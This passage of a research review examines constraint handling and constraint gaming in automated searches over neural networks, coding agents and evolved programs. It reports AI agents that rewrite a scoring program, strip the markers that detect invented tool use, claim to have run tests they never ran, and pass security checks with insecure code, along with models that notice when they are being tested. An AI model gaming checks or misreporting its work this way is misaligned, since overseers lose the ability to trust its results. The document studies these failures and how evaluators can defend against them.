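The closest existing experiment is in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023). The method ranked 32 networks by domination on two or three objectives, such as accuracy and fairness, or accuracy and resistance to manipulated images. Among networks that did not dominate each other, it ranked higher those furthest from the ones already ranked, to keep a range of trade-offs. Every two passes through the training data, the bottom quarter copied members of the top quarter.

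On every task, this ranking beat both PBT that selected on a single objective and PBT that selected on a combined score. Selecting on fairness alone produced mostly inaccurate classifiers. The fairness measures compare predictions for men and women, so a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone gets a perfect score. Selecting on accuracy alone led to poor resistance to manipulated images.

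Dushatskiy and colleagues measured success by the area covered by the whole range of trade-offs. A developer with a fixed limit needs only the most accurate network that meets it, and a population spread over the full range may have few networks close to that point. They did not compare their ranking with a method that enforces a limit, so the best way to add a limit to PBT remains an open question.

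#### Lucky passes and drift

A noisy safety check could also cause problems for all three approaches, especially when a search stores the check's results. The original algorithm scores members again after more training, but Xu and colleagues also allow copying from up to ten earlier records that match or beat the current best score. If those records included safety results, a member that wrongly passed the check once could be copied for many rounds.

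The second problem is that a limit that affects selection but not the loss is not enforced during training. Gradient descent could carry a network over the limit between comparisons, just as it lowered fitness in the simulations of Borghi and colleagues. Longer training between comparisons makes selection less likely to favor short-term gains, but it also gives networks more time to drift. Nobody appears to have measured how far they drift in practice, or how close to a limit the surviving networks end up.

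## Controlled comparisons in automated search over AI agents

None of the experiments with population-based training enforced a limit on what the trained networks do. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, October 2026) tested such a limit in a search over AI agents. It compared several ways of combining a score with a security requirement, much as Runarsson and Yao compared ranking rules on numerical problems.

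Each candidate is a harness, the software that turns a language model into an agent. It consists of the agent's instructions and tools, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the checks on the model's work. Every harness uses the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. In each generation, a language model studies where a harness failed and rewrites part of it. An acceptance rule then determines whether the new version replaces an old one.

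### Code that works and resists attack

The tasks come from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which the agent fills in a missing piece of code in a real C or C++ project. The evaluator runs the project's tests to see whether the code works, then runs an exploit, an input known to trigger a particular security flaw. The code counts as secure if the exploit fails. The agent cannot see the exploit while writing the code.

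The main measure is the share of tasks on which the code both works and is secure, which cannot be calculated from the separate rates of working code and secure code. Before any evolution, the harness produced working code on 20 of 30 tasks and secure code on 17. The code was both working and secure on 14 tasks (46.7%), though the separate counts would have allowed any number from 7 to 17.

Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses on 30 tasks and held out two more sets of 30 for testing. One set has the same families of crashes as the search tasks, and the other has families that do not appear in them. They report every rate as the mean of three runs.

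A hard threshold rejects any harness that falls below a set level. A weighted sum adds the two rates, with a weight of 25%, 50% or 75% on working code. The rule that Yu and colleagues favour uses the Tchebycheff formula, which depends only on the goal that lags most:

$$g = \max\{\lambda_F\,(z_F - F),\ \lambda_S\,(z_S - S)\}$$

Here $F$ and $S$ are the harness's rates of working and secure code, $z_F$ and $z_S$ are the best rates any harness has reached so far, and the weights $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_S$ sum to 1. A new harness replaces an old one if its $g$ is lower.

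Suppose the best rates so far are 80% on both goals, the current harness scores 70% on both, and the weights are 0.5 each. A new version produces working code 80% of the time but secure code only 65% of the time. The weighted sum rises from 70 to 72.5, so the weighted-sum rule accepts the change. The Tchebycheff rule rejects it because security now lags the best rate by 15 points instead of 10, which worsens the Tchebycheff value from 5 to 7.5.

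The search applies the formula with several pairs of weights and keeps a separate harness for each pair. It can therefore keep both a harness that is unusually secure and one that is unusually good at producing working code. At the end, Yu and colleagues compare the lower of each harness's two rates and choose the harness for which it is highest.

| Acceptance rule | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
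| No evolution | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Working code only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Hard threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Alternating between the goals | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Tchebycheff | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

Evolving for security alone made the code secure on three more tasks but did not increase the number of tasks where the code was both secure and working.

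### Why security stopped at 60%

Under the hard threshold, the code was secure on only one more task than before evolution. Yu and colleagues explain that a threshold rejects everything below it and treats everything above it as equal, so security stops improving once it is acceptable. The feasibility rules and the epsilon-constrained method share this property.

The table offers some support for this explanation. The search that ignored security also ended at 60.0%, as expected if the threshold had stopped mattering. But the explanation depends on the threshold's value, which Yu and colleagues do not give. If it was 55%, the unevolved harness would already have passed, and the threshold might never have rejected anything. If it was 80%, the search would never have reached it, which is a different problem. And if the search no longer needed to improve security, it should also have matched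 the search for working code alone, but it finished one task behind, with 21 against 22.

Each of the 30 tasks is worth 3.3 points, so small differences like this one are inconclusive. Averaging three runs should help, but the published figures look odd for averages. The mean of three runs would often fall between whole tasks, at 61.1% for example, yet every rate in this comparison is a whole number of tasks out of 30. Yu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs. If each rate comes from a single run, two equally good harnesses would differ by two or more tasks about two-thirds of the time. If each rate averages three full runs, that would still happen about a third of the time.

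The Tchebycheff rule's two-task lead over the weighted sum is therefore weak evidence that the rule is better, but its ten-task lead in security over the hard threshold is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about searches in which violating a constraint improves the main objective. Better harnesses tended to improve both the security and function rates, and in a run that used the Tchebycheff rule without the rest of the method, a single harness was best on both. In the welded beam problem, by contrast, using less steel brings the design closer to its safety limits. With the hard threshold, the search seems to have neglected a goal that it could have pursued with very little sacrifice. To observe boundary exploitation, researchers would need tasks on which security and function conflict, and Yu and colleagues call finding such tasks the most important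 next step.

#### How much the rule contributed

The full method has two other parts. The model that proposes changes edits the harness's tools, skills and control logic separately, and files each change as general or specific to one benchmark. A planner then assembles a workflow for each task. The Tchebycheff rule without these parts reached 63.3%. Adding separate editing raised this to 66.7%, and then adding the planner raised it to 76.7%.

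Yu and colleagues conclude that their advantage does not come from the rule alone, because the rule without the other two parts scored 63.3%, below the weighted sum's 70.0%. But they also report that the weighted sum was run with both of those parts, so the fair comparison is with the 76.7% that the rule scored with them. On that comparison, the rule adds two tasks, while the other parts together add four.

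### Gains that vanished on new tasks

All of these rates come from the tasks on which the harnesses evolved. Yu and colleagues also tested their own method and two existing systems on held-out tasks. One existing system, Meta-Harness, rewrites the whole harness at once. The other, the Darwin Gödel Machine, builds new agents from an archive of old ones, and they ran it with both goals merged into one reward. The table shows how many more tasks ended with secure code than under the unevolved harness.

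| Method | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crashes | New tasks, unfamiliar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, single reward | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness | +11 | +8 | +6 |

The single reward gained six tasks, or 20 points, on the 30 tasks used in the search, but nothing on new tasks, whether their crashes were familiar or unfamiliar. The search had apparently adapted to those 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues present the result on unfamiliar crashes as a failure to cope with a shift in the kind of task, but that shift cannot be the main cause, because the method also gained nothing on familiar crashes. On BaxBench, where agents write the server side of web applications, the single reward gained three tasks during search and, again, none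 on new tasks of the familiar kind.

The agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine runs show how this happened. One handled every repair as if the flaw were a read past the end of a buffer in text-decoding code. Another had a list of fixes that all assumed a write past the end of a buffer. A third assumed that the program had reserved slightly too little memory for text in one format. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the search to keep the agent.

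Yu and colleagues found nothing like this in their own runs. They credit a step that looks for assumptions tied to particular tasks and either generalises them or moves them to the benchmark-specific part of the harness. They tested this step on only six tasks, and with it one more task was solved in each of two settings.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains may have disappeared for reasons other than merging the goals into one reward, because the systems differ in many other ways. A separate comparison kept the objective, budget and starting harness fixed and changed only what evolution could edit. Rewriting the harness as a whole produced code that was both working and secure on 35.0% of the 60 held-out tasks, below the 43.3% without evolution. Editing tools, skills and logic separately gave 58.3%, and adding the planner gave 76.7%. The structure of the harness can evidently determine whether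 a gain lasts or reverses. It is unknown whether the acceptance rule matters as much, because Yu and colleagues report no held-out results for the hard threshold or the weighted sum.

### A perfect score

One variant of Harmony Harness reached 100% on every measure during search. Its code worked and the exploit failed on all 30 tasks. It differed from the version with separate editing in two ways. The model that proposed changes could read the evaluator's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness that produced working code at least as often as before.

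Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning harness wrote and found that it was not secure. They do not explain how it scored well anyway, but each task has only one known exploit, so a patch could block that input without fixing the underlying flaw. They also write that none of the harness's security carried over to new tasks, but they give no held-out figure for it, so the evidence is their inspection of the code.

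Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, because it relied on scores from the same tasks that the proposing model was trying to improve. The error output seems at least as likely a cause. The rule did not require better security, so it can't have done much to raise the security score to 100%. The edits probably raised it, guided by error output that may have shown how each exploit worked. If so, the case differs from the usual account of constraint gaming, in which random mutations happen to exploit a gap in the check and selection spreads them, because a language model that can read the check's output can aim for the gap directly. A run with the raw output but a stricter rule would help separate the two causes.

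The variant achieved its score without modifying the evaluator. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container with no network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. In a deliberate test without these protections, the agent rewrote the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on everything.

The harness also contains tests of its own parts, and evolution can edit these tests. Yu and colleagues therefore check that each new version still has all of its parent's tests, since the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it.

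### An archive of earlier agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a different part of the search, the choice of which agents to build on. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which modifies its own code to produce a successor. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help.

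A new agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. The search deletes all others, so this entry rule is a death penalty. It removed nearly half of the agents in the main run, where only 51.3% could still edit code. The rule suits its constraint because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce a successor. A working agent might be able to repair a broken one, but the system has no repair step.

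Agents with low scores stay in the archive and can become parents later. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, the stronger agent's weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be parents. This makes it harder for one lineage to take over than under PBT's truncation selection.

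Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has shorter programming tasks in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent, without an archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

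The gap between 50.0% and 23.0% overstates the value of variety, because the version without an archive also had no selection by score. It built on its latest agent that could edit code, even if that agent was worse than its parent. The version that always built on the best agent is a better comparison, and it suggests that spreading effort over the archive added about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the eight-point difference is probably not just luck. However, Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the other versions, and a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

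As with best-of-$n$, the winner's score overstated its performance. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% of the full benchmark, so its gain over the starting agent shrank from 24 points to 16.5. But much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

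#### Two dips in the winning lineage

Two agents in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Each later had a descendant that outscored all previous agents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

One successful path went through weaker agents, but this doesn't show that every successful path had to. The dips may also have been partly bad luck. Most agents were tested on at most 60 tasks, and a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. An archive would still be useful if so, because one unlucky test could not end a lineage.

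Both of the weaker agents at the dips could still edit code, so they met the constraint, unlike the infeasible "bridges" that helped on the numerical benchmarks. The experiment supports keeping feasible candidates with low scores, as the GSEMO algorithm does, but it does not test whether keeping infeasible ones would help.

#### Whether the agents really differ

An archive can hold many agents without much variety. Yu and colleagues measured how much the code differed among 137 harnesses from their BaxBench runs, on a scale from 0 (identical code) to 1 (nothing in common). The average distance between two harnesses was 0.345, but the average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.014. The collection contained 112 distinct harnesses or 9, depending on how different two harnesses had to be to count as distinct. The collection included intermediate versions that the search never scored, which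 makes near-copies more common.

Differences in code were also almost uncorrelated with differences in results (0.03 over the pairs with scores). Recording which tasks each agent solves might work better, as the novelty measure of Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues did with images. This could show whether an archive helps by preserving variety or only by offering a way back from bad changes.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

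The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that higher-scoring agents will have better successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) challenged this assumption by finding that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants do. PBT has a similar weakness because it favors quick gains.

A search over AI agents can choose parents by the record of the whole family, meaning an agent and all its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which pools every success and failure in the family. Suppose agent P solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 100, while agent Q solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 50 of 100. P's own success rate is higher, at 60% against 40%, but the search is more likely to build on Q because its family's rate is 48%, against 35% for P's.

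The choice is partly random. The search draws a number for each family from a probability distribution around its pooled success rate, then picks the family with the highest number. The distribution is wider for families with few tests, so they still have a chance of being picked and tested further. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, this search beat earlier methods on both SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less processor time.

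A new agent has no descendants, so the search can score it only on its own results. Pooling results across a family also does not protect against constraint gaming. If an agent finds a way around a check and its descendants inherit the workaround, all of their false successes raise the family's score.

### Evaluators that evolve too

A search has plenty of time to find the gaps in a fixed evaluator. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let some evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The evaluators are themselves AI agents, such as code reviewers or graders of mathematical proofs.

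The search runs in periods, and each evaluator stays fixed within a period so that its scores remain comparable. At the end of a period, another evaluator can replace the current one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as past decisions by human reviewers. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Without this step, replacing an evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

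The comparison between evaluators uses a cautious estimate of each one's success rate, so an evaluator is less likely to win by luck. One such estimate is the 5th percentile of the rates plausible given the evidence. An evaluator with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets about 64%, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 73% and wins despite its lower raw score.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search with an evolving code reviewer produced an agent that solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search without a reviewer. The reviewer supplemented the benchmark's own tests. This comparison does not separate the effect of having a reviewer from the effect of letting it evolve.

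The results are harder to interpret where AI evaluators also judge the final product. For scientific papers, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the judges were four AI reviewers, one of which came from the same search. For mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a system designed by people. This advantage disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own evolved grader out of the panel, with the evolved agent averaging 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

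Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a known bias toward AI-written papers. A paper reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the evolving search, the team collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions, somewhat fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

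That reward is itself a proxy. It favours rejecting the collected papers regardless of quality, so a reviewer could earn it by recognising the style of AI-written text. The examples with known answers limit this shortcut only if they include cases where it gives the wrong answer.

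## Case reports of candidates that pass a check and defeat its purpose

One variant of Harmony Harness scored 100% for security while writing insecure code. Researchers have reported many other cases of constraint gaming, from simulated creatures in the 1990s to recent searches over programs written by language models. In some cases, the evaluator didn't check a condition that its designer had assumed would hold. In others, a candidate altered the measurement or behaved differently during the test than outside it.

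### Conditions that nobody checked

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving altered versions of them, giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that limited each version's processor time to prevent endless computation. GenProg then produced versions that slept forever. These versions never finished, so a limit on elapsed time would have caught them, but they stayed within the limit on processor time because a sleeping program does no computation.

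Lehman and colleagues report only that the researchers eventually stopped such tricks by changing the score or forbidding certain actions. They do not explain how a program that never finishes could have passed its tests, so the case shows that the limit failed, but not that selection favoured the sleeping programs. The selective advantage is clearer in another GenProg experiment, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the numbers from the input, so GenProg's version passed by always returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

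#### Policies that compressed nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar failure much more fully. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself, so engineers discard part of it. Poudel and colleagues had a language model evolve programs that choose which tokens to keep. In the final tests, each program had to discard 88% of the tokens, leaving about 490 from a 4,096-token prompt.

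In two of four searches for programs that compress a model's cache, the winning program kept every token. Both winners scored 95.6 on a set of retrieval tasks, against 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Their code still moved the highest-rated tokens to the end of a list, but it no longer included the five characters that cut the list to the permitted length. The evaluator measured accuracy without counting tokens, so programs could score well without compressing anything.

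Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and retested the same programs. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the best policy from their other searches scored 84.6 within the limit. By comparison, using up the numerical tolerance on the benchmark problem g05 improved the result by only 0.001. The exploit may have caused the very low score of 27.0. If a program keeps every token, its token ratings don't affect its score, so selection can't improve those ratings.

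The exploit also appeared in a longer run, in a part of the code that the language model was not supposed to edit. At iteration 1,073, the leading program was genuine and scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of tokens. By iteration 1,264, a program without the five characters led with 95.6, and the search did not keep the genuine one. Comments in the file marked the code as off limits, but the prompt did not mention those comments, and the search software accepted edits anywhere in the file.

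Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by making it reject any program that did not return exactly the permitted number of distinct tokens. They also proposed a change of about ten lines to the search software to block edits outside the marked region.

#### Under-reported memory

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) describes a smaller and less obvious exploit. The researchers used a language model to evolve rules for choosing what to remove when a cache of recently used data is full. Each rule keeps notes about every stored object and has to report how much memory the notes take. The evolved rules reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure when it checked for free space, so the cache held more than its capacity allowed.

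This helps more when the objects are small. A cache of a million bytes has room for about 7,140 objects of 100 bytes if the notes for each object take 40 bytes. If the notes appear to take only 16 bytes, the simulator lets in about 8,620 objects, a fifth more. For objects of 4,096 bytes, the gain is only 0.6%.

The main text of *VULCAN* attributes the false reports to several of the fifty evolved rules, including the best, but its appendix attributes them to all fifty. If only some rules under-reported, selection may have favoured them for their higher scores. If all fifty did, there was no accurate rule to select, and the fault came from the way the model wrote the code. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the figures by hand, the best rule was still 1.2% to 13.7% better than removing the oldest object first, so much of its advantage was real.

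#### A force too large to record

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums that hold the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on it, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once.

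The controllers in Feldt's experiment created forces too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero. An unsigned 16-bit number, for example, returns to 0 after 65,535. No ranking rule can act on a violation that the evaluator records as zero, but an evaluator that rejects overflowing values would close this gap. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experiment also led to early work on deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

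#### Repairs that open another gap

Adding the missing condition does not always solve the problem. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The new top scorers were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They fell head first and swung their feet into the air, which improved their scores almost tenfold without any jumping.

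William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search produced one with every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model to exclude this exploit, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Interference with the measurement

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores but were still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the evaluator gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. Counting a missing file as a failure would fix the scoring, and storing the targets where candidates can't change them would prevent the deletion.

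This exploit did not need inheritance to spread, because a single deletion gave perfect scores to unrelated programs as well. The five missing characters in the cache programs, by contrast, helped only those programs' descendants. The deletion gave the program responsible no advantage over the others. Best-of-$n$ would be equally vulnerable if its candidates could write to the evaluator's files.

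#### Removing the markers

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a search in which coding agents rewrite their own code, the language model inside the agents sometimes claimed to have used tools when it had not. For example, it might write that it had run tests and that they had all passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-iteration search for agents that did not do this.

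To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agents' code add special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. When the model imitated tool use, it could copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text indicated an invention. On each of three tasks, an agent earned one point if the log showed no inventions. It could then earn a second by using real tools in every call to the model.

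One agent reached a perfect average score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its ancestry. Zhang and colleagues had instructed the agents not to change the markers used to detect invented tool use, but this agent had removed them from its code. The detector therefore found nothing, although the problem remained.

Another agent made genuine progress and averaged 1.67 over three tasks, or 5 points out of 6. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting the model's claims about tools that had not run. The exploit ranked above this partial fix by a single point on one task.

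The agents could not see the checking functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found such exploits more often when they left the functions visible, but gave no rates. Hiding the functions did not prevent this exploit, because the markers were in the agent's own code. A record of tool calls that the agent could not edit would have been harder to disable.

#### A list with a false length

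*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months, includes one user's account of AlphaEvolve creating a new type of list and changing the meaning of its length. For instance, if a score depends on how many points a program finds and the evaluator uses the list's own length function, such a program can report any number. The evaluator could avoid this by copying the result into an ordinary list and counting the entries itself.

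*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a more general defence, used in a search for faster ways to train a small language model. The programs in this search could change any part of the training code, including the formula for measuring the model's error, so the evaluator restored its own formula, data and sequence length each time it ran a program.

### Candidates that behave differently during a test

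Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to exclude such improvements. After every mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

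The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment. This requires no foresight, because the test removed every mutant whose improvement it detected, so only undetected improvements remained.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Requiring it to pass ten independent tests would have let it through less than 0.1% of the time.

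Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This checked replication in the population itself, so organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated. The winning networks ignored most information about the objects and switched between eating and not eating. Randomising the order was enough to stop this strategy from working.

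AI models can also show signs of recognising tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic also looks for test awareness in the model's internal activity. It found that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. These findings do not show that selection was the cause, because they compare different models rather than different amounts of selection, and a model might learn what tests look like from its training text.

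### What the case reports leave out

Lehman and colleagues received 90 anecdotes and published 32. The anecdotes show what can happen but not how often. Both numbers count surprising stories rather than searches, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Unreported cases could make constraint gaming look either more or less common than it is. Researchers have little reason to write up a search in which nothing odd happened, which inflates the apparent rate. But they can't report exploits they didn't notice, and several of these exploits attracted attention because the scores were too good. Feldt became suspicious when landings were nearly perfect, and Poudel and colleagues became suspicious when a compressed cache did as well as a full one. Dwivedula and colleagues found the false memory reports only by reading the code. An exploit that raises a score by 2% looks like ordinary progress,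 so the published cases probably overrepresent crude exploits.

Some of the cases are better evidence than others. Poudel and colleagues repaired the two cache programs and reran them to measure how much each had gained from the exploit. But their figure of two runs out of four is not a useful rate, because all four runs used the same starting program and evaluator, and the two runs found the same gap.

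Gaps of this kind may be common in evaluators. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), three of five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The case reports cannot show whether stronger selection makes constraint gaming more likely, because none of them compares the same search under weak and strong selection.

### If a language model can read the evaluator

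Blind mutation could have produced some of these exploits. Deleting five characters takes no understanding of the evaluator, and in the longer cache run, Poudel and colleagues used a language model with its reasoning turned off. The deletion may have been accidental, but selection favors an edit that raises the score whether or not it was deliberate. Random edits would hardly ever produce a list with a false length, because that takes several pieces of code that work together. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* suggests that AlphaEvolve's exploits can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes the mutations.

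Zhang and colleagues observed that access to the evaluator's code can help a model find exploits, but it may also help a model follow the rules. Dwivedula and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a coding agent that could read the simulator's code. None of the agent's ten rules under-reported its memory use, perhaps because the agent could learn what the figure was for. However, four of the ten changed values in the simulator that they were only allowed to read. Another fault, an attempt to free the same memory twice, went undetected because the tests never ran that part of the code. Dwivedula and colleagues do not show that these violations raised any scores, so the violations may be ordinary bugs rather than constraint gaming.

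Unlike random mutation, a language model can also follow instructions, but instructions are not a reliable safeguard, as the agent that removed its markers shows. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before they write because they expect such models to respect an unenforced rule more often, though they did not test this.

Developers can instead limit what the model is able to change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on automated research into faster computer systems, recommends restricting edits for this reason. Dwivedula and colleagues found that a very tight restriction can reduce performance. They let the model write only the code that chose which of eight objects to remove from the cache. This prevented the violations, but the best rule was at most 7.8% better than removing the oldest object first, compared with 13.7% for the corrected rule from the unrestricted search.

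Their own system, Vulcan, is a compromise in which the model writes a scoring function in a restricted programming language and trusted code manages the memory. On some workloads, the resulting rules had up to half as many cache misses as human-designed rules.

A second AI agent can also review the candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a reviewer agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the evaluation. If the reviewer judges that a candidate exploits the evaluator, the candidate cannot become a parent. This keeps known tricks from spreading, but the reviewer is itself a check, so selection will favour any exploit it misses.

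AlphaEvolve uses an AI critic to look for loopholes in an experiment's set-up before the search begins. The critic caught many familiar problems, but exploits remained common in the mathematicians' experiments. The mathematicians often ran a short trial search, looked at what it produced, and revised the experiment before starting a longer run.

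## Audits of logged searches

An audit checks the winner of every run, including the unremarkable ones, so it can measure how often searches go wrong, which a collection of case reports cannot. In October 2026, Tal Oved and colleagues at IBM Research published an audit of 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They also measured how much evolution gained over asking a language model for many separate programs.

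### The winners of 600 runs

Three of the five tasks concern computer systems: ordering database transactions to finish sooner, copying data cheaply between cloud providers (Cloudcast), and serving requests to language models (PRISM). The other two are geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem). Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times each on every task. In each run, gpt-5-mini wrote 200 programs. As a control, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

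*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored 21,277, about five times as much as independent sampling achieved, but scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator used three workloads of 100 transactions and checked only that each schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, so a schedule with a single transaction passed and finished very quickly. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions and scored 4,973, 13% more than the 4,386 scored by the best complete schedule. This exploit would have been much easier to miss, because a 13% gain looks like ordinary progress.

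To find such programs, the team went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its logged score beat the best score that had passed the check so far. The check counted the transactions the program scheduled or measured the share of the data it delivered. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. PRISM's logs already recorded the share of requests served.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with an invalid winner |
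|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that delivered nothing, or misstated their own price | 4 of 113 |
| PRISM | Programs that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Of the 593 winners, 29 (about 5%) were invalid, but the share ranged from zero to 18% depending on the task. The two geometry evaluators check the program's output directly. PRISM's scorer gives unserved requests far too little weight. It adds the share of requests served, which is at most 1, to a second term worth about 25 in good programs. Refusing nearly all requests therefore lowers the score by less than one point out of about 26, which is underpenalization in Runarsson and Yao's sense.

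These rates cover only winning candidates, and the audit could find only the kinds of failure the team knew to look for. Seven Cloudcast winners could not be rerun.

### How one exploit fills a population

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Nearly all the copies must have been inherited rather than discovered separately. Winning exploits appeared in 3 of 120 runs, or about once per 8,000 candidates, so a run of 200 independent programs would have only about a 2.5% chance of containing even one. Once an exploit has the highest score, the search keeps choosing it as a parent and giving it to the language model to improve.

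OpenEvolve keeps a population of 40. If those 40 were the top programs from this run, the population would contain no valid schedule, and the search would have only invalid ones to build on. In three runs, Oved and colleagues found only the exploit among the top programs, and they left these runs out of the corrected comparison. Leaving them out makes the methods concerned look slightly better than they are, because a developer would have paid for those runs and received nothing usable.

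Removing the exploits cut AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling on this task from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's advantage stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners scheduled every transaction.

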